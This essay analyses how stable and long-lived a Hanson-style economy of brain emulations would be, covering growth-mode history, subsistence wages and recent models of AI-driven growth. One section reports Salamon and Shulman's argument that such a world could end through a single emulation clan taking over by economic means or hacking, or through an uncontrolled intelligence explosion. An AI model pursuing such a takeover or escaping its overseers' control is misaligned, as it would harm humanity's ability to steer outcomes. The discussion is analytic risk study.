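# The stability of an economy of brain emulations, and what could end it

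## What a brain emulation is and what kind of economy is imagined

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It would have the person's memories, skills and temperament, and could do the person's job. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Science fiction writers have used the idea for decades, and philosophers ask whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been asking since the 1990s what would happen to work, wages and population if emulations became cheap. He expects that they would soon do almost all the work, in an economy that grows far faster than today's and leaves biological humans at its margins. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) gives the fullest account ("em" is his abbreviation of "emulation"). Whether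 such an economy could last depends a good deal on his assumptions about it.

### From a brain to a program

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define an emulation as a model that has all the relevant properties of a system, matched one to one, so that its behaviour arises from the same internal causes as the original's. They use "simulation" for a model that has only some of the system's properties. A brain emulation doesn't have to do exactly what the original does, because brains are noisy and even two emulations of the same person would soon diverge. Its behaviour only has to stay within the range of what that person might have done.

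In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described the three technologies needed to make a brain emulation. The first is fast, cheap computers that can do a great many things in parallel. The second is a way to scan a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution. The third is a model of each type of brain cell that computes the cell's outgoing signals and changes in state from its incoming signals. Engineers would then match every cell in the scan to the model for its type, connect the models as the cells connect in the brain, and run them together.

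This recipe doesn't require anyone to know how a brain produces thought. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan's interview for Scientific American, Hanson explains this by comparison with moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same, which is like designing an artificial intelligence from scratch. Brain emulation is like the other option, which is to write an emulator that makes the new machine look like the old one, then run the old program unchanged. This requires understanding the old machine but not the program.

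Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that there is a level of detail, somewhere between single atoms and whole brain regions, below which the finer workings can be replaced by a summary of their effects. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most of those present put this level between a model of individual firing neurons and one that also tracks chemical concentrations inside parts of cells. They thought emulation at this level would need scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

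Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish several kinds of success that popular discussion conflates. An emulation might be able to do all the tasks of a job normally done by humans. It might also be conscious, or be a true continuation of the person whose brain was scanned. The economic argument requires only that emulations can do the job, so Hanson can set aside questions of consciousness and personal identity.

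### What software allows

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. An employer can train one emulation and copy it. The copy starts with the same memories and skills as the original, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ.

A computer can also store the state of an emulated mind and start it again later. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, meaning minutes as the emulation experiences them. An emulation whose hardware was destroyed would then lose only a few minutes of memory. But a thief who stole a saved state could run it, interrogate it, torture it or hire it out in competition with its owner.

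The same emulation can run faster on more hardware. Hanson assumes that the cost of running it is proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Suppose an emulation costs *c* per hour to run at human speed. At *s* times human speed, it costs *s* × *c* per hour of clock time and experiences *s* hours in that time. Each subjective hour therefore costs *c* at any speed in this range, so work can be finished sooner at no extra cost.

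Running slowly, on the other hand, costs very little per calendar year. A worker who runs at a thousand times human speed and then retires to a thousandth of human speed cuts its yearly cost by a factor of a million, though it would experience only about nine hours in that year. An emulation whose job is finished could therefore slow down instead of being deleted. It could also pause altogether and resume when somebody pays for the hardware.

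### The baseline economy

In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson describes many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, living in a few tall, hot, very dense cities. Racks of computer hardware take up about half of the cities' volume, and pipes for cooling and transport take up the other half. The typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. Most emulations do office work in a very comfortable and beautiful virtual reality, and a minority have robotic bodies. At the typical speed, a body that felt natural would be two millimetres tall.

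The density follows partly from the speed. People's fastest reactions take about a tenth of a second, so an emulation running a thousand times faster reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time. Typical emulations can therefore meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay only if their hardware is no more than about 15 kilometres apart, the figure Hanson gives.

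Most of this population would be copies of very few people, because an employer who can train one emulation and copy it a million times has little reason to settle for the second best. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and he expects the thousand or so humans best suited to the work to account for most emulations. He has also given lower figures, suggesting perhaps 300 humans in the 2012 talk and the best few hundred in an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*. Clans would also act as organisations. Hanson expects the law to hold a clan liable for what its members do, and the clan to police them to protect its reputation. A clan could also use the recorded lives of millions of near-identical members to advise each one.

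Output would double roughly every month, or faster. Growth is slower today because factories can make machines quickly but not workers, and a worker with a thousand machines produces little more than one with five hundred. Once factories can make workers too, this limit disappears. Hanson bases the growth rate on two estimates. One is the time that today's factories would need to reproduce their own mass. The other comes from history. By his figures, the population of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and that of farmers about every 1,000, while industrial output doubles about every 15. Each change of era therefore multiplied the growth rate by between 64 and 256. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson himself describes the pattern as poorly understood.

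This growth would not feel fast to a typical emulation. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar month is about 83 subjective years, so the economy would double about once in a long career. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time.

Wages would be near subsistence, which for an emulation is the cost of the hardware, energy, cooling and space it needs to run. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of that cost, because anyone can add another copy of a willing worker. This poverty would not bring hunger, dirt or illness, but most emulations would have to work at least half their waking hours to exist.

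Biological humans could not earn a living competing with such workers. In Hanson's account, they live far from the cities, mostly in comfortable retirement, on the returns from land, shares and other assets. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth grows quickly because a portfolio that keeps pace with the economy doubles when the economy does. Anyone who owned no assets when the emulations arrived would have no such income.

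### One worker's day

In his 2012 talk, Hanson describes a plumber who works two hours a day. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, and each copy does one two-hour job. When the jobs are finished, 999 of the copies end, and the remaining one has the rest of the day off.

This plumber remembers a life of leisure. If the waking day lasts 16 hours, work takes up an eighth of it. But all the copies together work 2,000 hours that day, and only one of them has the 14 hours of leisure, so work fills more than 99 per cent of the total time they live through. Both descriptions are correct, and the difference between them matters when judging whether these are good lives.

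A short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", is made for a task of a few hours. In the book, short-lived copies do most of the work, and at any one moment most emulations are short-lived copies. Hanson estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. This is about what one would expect if nobody has to pay for the worker's rest, since an emulation that works 12 hours a day, as he thinks many would, costs twice as much per hour worked as a copy that only works. But whatever a short-lived copy learns on the job is lost when the copy ends.

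A short-lived copy can also inspect confidential papers, report only whether it found a violation of the law, and then end without revealing anything else it read. In a large project, one emulation can draw up the plan and then split into one copy for each part, so that every copy remembers making the plan.

The arrangement works only if workers accept it. Hanson thinks members of the successful clans would, because they would not regard the end of such a copy as a death. They would ask themselves, "Do I want to remember this?" A copy that preferred to go on could retire to a very slow speed. For longer jobs, he expects whole teams to be copied together and later retire together, so that friends and lovers stay with the versions of each other they know.

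### The method and its assumptions

Hanson assumes one change to the world, the arrival of cheap emulations, and uses standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to work out the consequences. Where he has to choose a value or a circumstance, he picks either the most likely one or the one that is easiest to analyse. The result is a baseline for working out variations, and he expects the real future to be stranger. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves its own book if it has at least a one per cent chance of happening, and that this one does.

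The detailed scenario rests on three assumptions besides the feasibility of emulation. The first is that emulations arrive before non-emulation AI (AI that people design or train instead of copying from a brain) can replace human workers. Hanson supposes that such AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations appear. In a talk with the same title as his book, *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come toward human ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At a steady pace, the full distance would take two to four centuries.

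Second, Hanson assumes that engineers can alter an emulated mind only slightly. The mind is a "big opaque black box", in the words of the 2012 talk, and must be used whole or not at all. Nobody can cut out the part that does music, or merge two copies that have diverged, though the book allows a limited set of tweaks. This assumption lets Hanson use evidence about human beings to predict how emulations would behave.

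The third assumption is strong competition with little regulation, and no worldwide authority that limits copying. Hanson starts from supply and demand because he thinks economists make their best predictions there. He does not claim that there should be no rules, or that power would never concentrate. He grants that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome he describes, though it would need intrusive surveillance.

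Hanson (1994) had already described most of this economy in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine Extropy. He supposed that AI would prove harder than copying brains, that cheap copying would set off a population explosion, and that wages would fall as the people most willing to be copied came to predominate. He also expected some emulations to think of a failed copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, which is close to the attitude that his later account of short-lived copies relies on. The book added the cities, the clans as institutions and the working day. In the Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), seven years after the book, he presents much the same economy, again using supply and demand.

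In the essay, Hanson also named two developments that would end the era. AI could reach human level at a competitive hardware cost, or people could come to understand the brain well enough to modify minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of them. Either would remove one of the assumptions he later based the book on.

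## What "stable" means and how long such an economy might last

Hanson expects the economy of emulations to last perhaps a year or two. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who study the risks of advanced AI, say that emulation "is not a stable state". These claims are not necessarily equivalent, because "stable" has at least four meanings in this debate, and an economy can be stable in one sense but not in the others.

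In the sense most familiar to economists, an economy is stable if prices and quantities return to their earlier levels after a shock. Suppose a fire destroys a tenth of all hardware in an economy that doubles every month. Hardware rents rise, some emulations pause, and factories replace the lost hardware in about five days, because at that rate the economy grows by a ninth in that time. Rents and wages then return to their old levels.

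An economy that recovers this well can still be short-lived. It might survive the fire and end three months later because someone has built a non-emulation AI that does the same work for less. How long the economy lasts is therefore a separate question from how well it recovers, and so is what kind of mind does the work. Markets, cities and low wages could continue for ages while employers altered their workers until little about them was human, and the result would no longer be the economy Hanson describes.

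In the remaining sense, an economy is stable if it changes slowly enough for someone to predict what comes next, which depends on who is predicting. A typical emulation would see the economy double about once in its career and could plan its life accordingly, while a biological human would see it double twelve times a year.

### A year or two, or "several millennia"

In the book, Hanson writes that this year or two may seem like "several millennia" to typical emulations. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years in that time. If output doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2^12, or about 4,000, in one year and 2^24, or about 17 million, in two.

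Hanson's figures for speed and duration imply one or two subjective millennia, not several. An emulation would have to run at 1,500 times human speed to fit 3,000 subjective years into two calendar years. The mismatch matters little, since Hanson gives both the speed and the duration as rough magnitudes.

### The argument from past eras

The estimate comes mainly from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models world output over the last two million years, using 54 data points, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. No single rate of exponential growth fits the data, so Hanson used a sequence of "growth modes", each with its own steady rate.

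In his simplest model, world output is a sum of exponential terms. The fastest-growing term starts out too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the others and then sets the overall growth rate. His preferred model combines two terms x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the plain sum when a equals 1. The change in growth rate is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is close to zero. With three terms, this model gave the following results.

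| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The industrial doubling time here is shorter than the 15 years or so the economy has actually taken to double. Hanson attributes the difference to a slow change from farming growth to industrial growth, which he says is still under way.

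He suggests that the sequence may arise because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people may keep discovering new ways to grow by chance, with the number of chances proportional to the size of the economy. Either way, the length of an era depends on how much the economy has grown, so it makes sense to measure it in doublings rather than years. Foraging and farming each lasted eight or nine doublings. If emulations bring monthly doubling and their era lasts for a similar number of doublings, it will end in eight or nine months.

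In his talk on the book, Hanson says that monthly doubling would continue "for a year or two" until something else happened. That allows 12 to 24 doublings, more than either of the two completed eras had. In the abstract of a later version of the growth paper, Hanson says that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred. A year of monthly doubling would multiply it by about 4,000. A year or two is therefore longer than the historical pattern suggests.

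Humans have always thought at the same speed, so past eras can't show whether an era ends after a certain number of economic doublings or a certain amount of thinking. Emulations would separate the two, because each doubling would take them about 83 subjective years, compared with 15 in the industrial era, giving them over five times as long to think per doubling. If the next era depends mainly on research, it could arrive after fewer doublings than the record suggests, but if it depends on large-scale building, doublings remain the better measure.

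### How much three cases can support

Only two of the three human eras have ended, so any estimate of an era's usual length rests on two cases. In Hanson's preferred model, if the industrial era had lasted for as much growth as foraging or farming produced, a new mode would already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only a mode's own growth while it is dominant, the dates move to 2067 and 2075. He also makes a comparison with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times in 550 million years. An emulation economy that doubled every month would reach 16 doublings in 16 months, but brain size is not economic output, and Hanson admits that the comparison is loose.

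The doubling time after the next jump in the growth rate is also uncertain. In the preferred model it is 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump the next one resembles. The plain sum of exponentials fits the data only with a fourth term, a growth mode that begins in 1730 and doubles every 58 years. This splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, and if the next jump resembles one of those, the doubling time will be one year or four years. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent.

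Hanson's stated doubling time has shifted accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced the first version, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, the abstract gave a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The table below shows how long the era would last across this range, assuming eight doublings and emulations running at a thousand times human speed.

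| Next doubling time | Calendar length of the era | Subjective length |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | about 4 months | about 350 years |
| 1 month | 8 months | about 670 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 8,000 years |
| 4 years | 32 years | 32,000 years |

Hanson's second argument for monthly doubling is based on the time factories would need to reproduce their own mass. It does not depend on this history, and it helps narrow the range. But it supports only the growth rate and sets no limit on the number of doublings.

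Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth because it had the industrial mode arriving in about 2060 instead of 2020, but it got the new doubling time almost exactly right. Hanson concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates, which makes it hard to predict how long an era will last.

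There is very little data for the oldest era. Hanson distrusted the older population figures for the time before 10,000 BC and replaced them with two estimates he chose, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. Fifty-fold growth over 1.25 million years is 5.6 doublings of about 220,000 years each, so these two points alone nearly determine the foraging growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions Hanson's complaints about the early figures but finds that its overall conclusions hardly depend on those figures.

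A more serious problem is that the eras may not be distinct. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of continuous acceleration to similar historical data. Before depreciation and random shocks are added, the growth rate in the model equals s × y^B, where y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the full model's predictions. When Roodman plots output on logarithmic axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from a straight line.

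In such a model, the economy's doubling time falls to one month and then keeps shrinking. Without the shocks and depreciation, the formula reaches infinite output after 1/(B × g), which is about 2.6 of the current doubling times, or 2.6 months for an economy that is doubling monthly. Infinite output would violate the laws of physics, so Roodman takes the result to mean that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He thinks the world system may be less stable than traditional growth theory suggests.

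Hanson had tried a curve of this type and found that it missed the data by 10 per cent on average. But the curve has at most three adjustable numbers and his own models have eight, so his models should be expected to fit more closely. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he also looks for support in archaeology, citing stone-pointed spears far older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden creative revolution 50,000 years ago. Such a revolution would fit neither his model nor one of continuous acceleration, so the finds do not help to choose between Hanson and Roodman.

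### Patterns within an era

Hanson has also guessed at what might happen during the era of emulations. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, also on Overcoming Bias, he observes that each past era had a major cycle about a third as long as its doubling time. Foragers had ice ages, farmers had the rise and fall of empires, and industry has the business cycle. The rule gives cycles of roughly 75,000, 300 and 5 years. For an economy that doubled every month, Hanson puts the cycle at about a week, though a third of a month is ten days. An emulation at the typical speed would experience that as 19 to 27 years. Workers would go through several booms and slumps in a career, and the worst of a slump might pass overnight while biological investors slept.

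In the second pattern, a pair of innovations, one in communication and one in calculation, appears around the middle of each era. Foragers had language and reasoning. Farmers had writing from about 5,000 years ago and mathematics textbooks from about 4,000. The industrial era had the telegraph and the computer. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but Hanson thinks each pair made the next era possible, since it is hard to imagine industry without writing and mathematics, or emulations without digital computers.

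He suggests two things that emulations might invent in turn. One is a better language for expressing and manipulating brain states, which would let emulations share thoughts and run part of their thinking on other hardware. The other is something like a combinatorial prediction market, in which people bet on combinations of events and the prices give probabilities for many connected questions.

Hanson calls this "a weak inference from a rough pattern in only three data points", and even this overstates the evidence, because nobody knows when reasoning and language evolved. The industrial dates also fit poorly. He puts the start of the era 16 to 24 decades ago and the telegraph 18 decades ago, so the telegraph came either before the era began or as late as a quarter of the way through the era so far. His first suggestion, that emulations could express and manipulate brain states, would also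 conflict with the book's assumption that their minds are black boxes. If it came true, the economy might stop being one of human-like minds before any slowdown or collapse.

### Salamon and Shulman's map

Salamon and Shulman start from the risks of advanced AI, not from economic history. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, sorts possible states of the world into those it would leave and those it would not. "Business as usual", the present state, is one that the world would leave, and so is emulation. There are four lasting states:

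- totalitarianism
- a controlled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities while people keep its goals in line with theirs
- an uncontrolled intelligence explosion
- human extinction

She gives several reasons why a world of emulations would not last. If human researchers can design non-emulation AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so they will succeed unless something permanently stops the research. People could try out variations on emulated brains and fill all the available hardware with copies of any that worked. A single clan could take over, by economic means or by hacking. Where competition continued, it could weaken the values that emulations had inherited from humans.

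In Salamon's sense, a state is stable if the world stays in it once it gets there. This definition doesn't specify how long the world takes to leave an unstable state. If the world leaves a state at an average rate of h times a year, it stays there for 1/h years on average, and the state is unstable for any h above zero. Hanson's one to two years corresponds to an h between 0.5 and 1. If h were 0.001, the economy of emulations would last a thousand calendar years on average, but it would still be unstable.

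Salamon is interested in which lasting state the world ends up in, and whether going through emulation improves the odds. She thinks it probably does. One reason is subjective time. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead in emulation could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. Like Hanson's "several millennia", this figure comes from converting calendar time into subjective time. But Hanson's scenario may not provide enough calendar time, since four years is at least twice as long as his whole era. A lead of that kind would have to delay or replace the competitive economy he describes.

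The map leaves out a possibility that Hanson takes seriously. He expects physical limits to end economic growth eventually. Unless some authority regulates reproduction everywhere, he thinks the very distant future will consist of many separate cultures, with little innovation and living standards near subsistence. That state would last without a ruler or an intelligence explosion, and it would not necessarily involve extinction. Whether it belongs on the map depends on whether competition between many powers can continue indefinitely or must end with one of them in control.

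### Whether anyone can forecast such an era

Salamon's map requires only a list of outcomes, whereas Hanson describes the working day, the buildings and the swearing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, doubts that anyone can forecast in that much detail. His review of Hanson's book on the blog, *Book Review* (2016), is favourable, but he thinks Hanson overstates how well past forecasters did.

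Hanson's evidence for that record includes a scored collection of a thousand technology forecasts, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander replies that everyone except Watkins was forecasting only 10 to 30 years ahead, and mostly predicting simple numbers. Only Watkins tried to describe a society, and by Alexander's count just eight of his 28 predictions were even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly foresaw telephones that could call anywhere in the world, but wrongly expected people to eradicate all animals and insects and to drop the letters C, X and Q from the alphabet.

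The lost letters illustrate a more general objection, that it is hard to know in advance which inefficiencies will survive. In Alexander's reading, Watkins assumed that people would drop whatever was inefficient, but English has kept all 26 letters. Hanson often makes a similar assumption, that strong competition will push emulations toward efficient institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades. Competition does remove some inefficiencies, but it leaves others in place.

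Hanson does not claim much certainty. As Slate Star Codex quotes him, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent allowing for the chance that they do not. The first figure is close to eight out of 28, or 29 per cent. The two measure different things, but they suggest that Alexander and Hanson disagree less about accuracy than the tone of the criticism implies. They disagree more about whether a forecast with that success rate should go into so much detail.

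Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, does not mention Watkins. Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly all the book's claims about what would happen if cheap emulations came next, and disagrees only about how likely that is and how good the result would be. This conclusion is hasty, because doubts about the method apply to the main claims as well. However, Hanson limits those claims in time. He says he is not offering "any long term assurances", and he defends his picture of the workers only for the early part of the era.

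The era's short length also makes it difficult to predict. Hanson says in his talk that he describes life after the transition because settled people are easier to predict than people during an upheaval. But he allows up to ten years for the transition and only a year or two for the era itself, so the settled period could be much shorter in calendar time than the upheaval before it. His method still makes sense for fast emulations, who would experience centuries in that time and could get used to their world. It works much less well for the biological humans who would own much of the capital and perhaps still run the governments.

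### A disagreement about duration, or about what counts as long

None of these writers thinks that an economy of emulations would last long in calendar time. Hanson estimates one or two years. Alexander repeats that figure without disputing it, and it is consistent with Salamon's view, though Salamon gives no length of time. They disagree partly about what counts as long. Hanson thinks the era deserves a book because its inhabitants would live through more history than the industrial world has had so far. Salamon is concerned with where the world finally ends up, and so treats the same period as a transition.

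Hanson and Salamon disagree about duration measured in subjective time. Hanson's scenario needs emulations to go through many subjective centuries before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch or learns to redesign emulations' minds. Salamon expects emulated researchers to speed up that work. If they succeeded after 50 subjective years, the era would last about 18 calendar days. The economy would not have doubled once, and Hanson's cities would be mostly unbuilt.

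How long the era feels also depends on how fast a person runs. An emulation that had retired to a thousandth of human speed would experience a two-year era as less than 18 hours. In that time, its savings and hardware would have to survive 2,000 subjective years of other people's business and politics.

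## Whether wages at the cost of hardware form a stable equilibrium

Hanson's prediction of very low wages rests on Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Industrial economies escaped this because output grew faster than population. Econlib's reviewer of Hanson's book calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but thinks it "finally comes into its own" once anyone can copy a mind like software.

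### The argument and a worked example

The argument has four steps:

1. Copying a trained emulation costs almost nothing beyond the hardware that the copy runs on.
2. Whenever an hour of work pays more than an hour of hardware costs, someone will make another copy to do it.
3. Each added worker lowers the wage, because employers fill the most valuable jobs first.
4. Copying therefore continues until the wage equals the running cost.

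Let w(N) be the hourly wage when N emulations are working, and c the hourly cost of running one. Copying stops when w(N) = c.

Suppose the wage is 50 × (N/N₀)^(−1/2) dollars an hour, where N₀ is the initial workforce, and c is $1. The exponent is illustrative and means that quadrupling the workforce halves the wage. The wage starts at $50 and falls to $1 once the workforce has grown 2,500-fold (50²), a little over 11 doublings. After that, another copy no longer pays for itself. The last two columns of the table are in dollars an hour per member of the initial workforce.

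| Workforce (N/N₀) | Hourly wage | Total wages | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | $5.00 | 500 | 400 |
| 625 | $2.00 | 1,250 | 625 |
| 2,000 | $1.12 | 2,236 | 236 |
| 2,500 | $1.00 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 3,000 | $0.91 | 2,739 | −261 |

Total wages rise 50-fold while the hourly wage falls 50-fold, so the economy becomes far larger as its workers become poorer. At the equilibrium, workers spend everything they earn on hardware.

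The second step needs only a few willing people. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who would accept a copy of herself if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start life in debt for its own hardware. A few such lawyers can bring the wage down to about the lowest that any of them will accept, and that lawyer's copies then do much of the contract law. The wage floor is therefore the running cost or the lowest income an able volunteer will accept, whichever is higher.

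Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job covers the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Training that costs $10 million adds $10 per copy if the job needs a million copies, but $10,000 per copy if it needs only a thousand. Talent by itself earns almost no premium, because the most able worker is as easy to copy as any other. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson concludes that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

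### What restores the wage after a shock

If a fire like the one described earlier destroyed a fifth of the hardware, the workforce would fall from 2,500 to 2,000 times its initial size and the wage would rise to $1.12. But copies would bid up the rent on the surviving hardware to $1.12 as well, so its owners would get the extra 12 cents and workers would gain nothing. The higher rent would make new hardware profitable to build, and the wage would fall back as factories replaced what was lost.

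The opposite mistake is to make too many copies. With 3,000 times the initial workforce, the wage is 91 cents an hour, which is 9 cents less than each worker's hardware costs. The wage recovers only when one worker in six stops working. In a farming economy, hunger, disease and fewer births reduced the workforce. An emulation that cannot pay for its hardware would have to pause, go into storage, end, or find someone to support it.

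An emulation could not close the gap by running more slowly, because a subjective hour costs the same and earns the same wage at any speed. Slowing down would only make its savings last longer in calendar time. An emulation with $1,000 can buy a thousand subjective hours, which last six weeks at human speed or 114 years at a thousandth of that speed. The wage may recover in the meantime, but nobody has to restart a stored worker when a fresher copy can do the job.

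While hardware is scarce at the start of the era, employers might still pay $20 an hour for an emulation's work, but competition among copies would push hardware rents to $20 an hour too. Emulations could therefore be living at subsistence long before their work became cheap. For that, hardware would have to double 11 times, which would take 11 months if it doubled every month, as Hanson's economy does. Some of that growth could happen during the transition, but wages might still be falling for much of an era that lasts only a year or two.

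### Hanson's growth model

The worked example keeps technology and the stock of equipment fixed. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, lets both grow. The model, from 2001, covers any machine that can do a person's job, including emulations. Output Y is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U.

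An ordinary computer complements labour, because raising M makes each worker more productive. Trammell's example in *Capital in the 22nd Century* is that hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, while plentiful hammers make hands more valuable. A machine worker instead adds to L directly, so it replaces a human worker.

At first, computers are too expensive for anyone to build machine workers, so U is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per head. As the price of computers falls, a computer eventually earns as much doing a worker's job as it does in ordinary use. From then on, investors keep the two returns equal, and the wage equals a computer's rent.

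The rent on a computer must cover both interest and the computer's loss in value as newer ones get cheaper. If interest is 10 per cent a year and computer prices fall at 35 per cent, a year's rent is 45 per cent of the purchase price. With a constant interest rate, rents fall as fast as computer prices, and wages fall with them because they still equal the running cost. In Hanson's example, rents and wages both halve every two years.

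The steady growth rate of output before machine workers arrive is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with a at 1 per cent a year, h at 1.5 per cent and p at about 35 per cent. The result is 4.3 per cent a year, or a doubling every 16 years. Once machines can do all the work, computers take over labour's exponent, so γ becomes 0.27 and the human term disappears. Growth rises to 45 per cent a year and output doubles every 18 months.

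Growth speeds up partly because computers improve faster than other technology and now account for a much larger part of production, and partly because the economy can make its own workers, as in Hanson's later scenario. Hanson's figures imply that the number of machine workers doubles about every 10 months. Output doubles only every 18 months, so consumption per worker falls.

A doubling time of 18 months is still much longer than the one month in Hanson's later scenario. But he chose conservative assumptions, and raising the exponents by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months. If technology also improves with production experience, the doubling time becomes extremely sensitive to the exponents. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts it from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model therefore gives good reason to expect faster growth,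 but not any particular rate.

### What recent models confirm and change

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek find that, across a wide range of models, growth rises sharply and the share of income paid to human labour falls towards zero when machines can replace workers and build more machines. They find the effect on wage levels much less certain.

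A comparison with immigration casts doubt on the third step of the subsistence argument. Robots with the same abilities as people are like immigrants with the same skills as the native population. Added workers lower wages only while some other input stays fixed. If all inputs can expand together, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the newcomers.

The equality between wages and hardware costs still holds despite this objection, because investors can use capital to build either tools or workers, and they will shift it until both earn the same return. But we cannot infer from this equality alone that wages are low, because hardware could be expensive.

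In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy whose total capacity for computation, or "compute", grows without limit until machines do all the work that growth depends on. A person's wage then settles at the value of the compute needed to do the same work. It stays above zero because that compute could have produced something else. An emulation needs the whole brain model whether it is cleaning a floor or arguing a case, so Restrepo's rule would give nearly everyone the same wage, as Hanson also predicts.

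In Restrepo's model, wages do not keep falling as they do in Hanson's. Restrepo also argues that total human wages would be at least as high as before such machines arrived. Some workers could move to a zone without the machines and produce as they did before. If this would raise total output, it would already have happened in a competitive economy, so those workers must be earning at least their old wages outside the zone. Human wages still shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second, while all human brains together perform at most about 10^28.

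This seems to contradict Hanson's claim that biological humans could not earn a living. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what else is scarce. Restrepo grants that the proof fails if production needs another limited resource, because the zone would have to compete for it. In Hanson's model, the exponents add up to 0.77, as if inputs that cannot grow accounted for the remaining 0.23 of production. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5 per cent. Wages fall in their analysis when they include land and assume that machines replace workers perfectly and that all new technology improves only the machines.

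Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also argues that human wages could fall too low to live on. Biological humans have the most to lose because a wage that only covers an emulation's hardware may not cover food and housing.

### Land, energy and cooling

Scarce land would not prevent much faster growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the steady growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that cannot accumulate, such as land. Today, capital can accumulate and earns about 33 per cent of income, so the divisor is 0.67. If machines replaced labour and only a 5 per cent land share remained, the divisor would be 0.05 and growth would be about 13 times faster.

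Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit on resources is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. They note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But a 5,000-fold increase takes only about 12 doublings. If energy use grew in step with an economy that doubled every month, it would match all that sunlight in about a year, around the time Hanson expects the era to end. A hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would add less than seven months.

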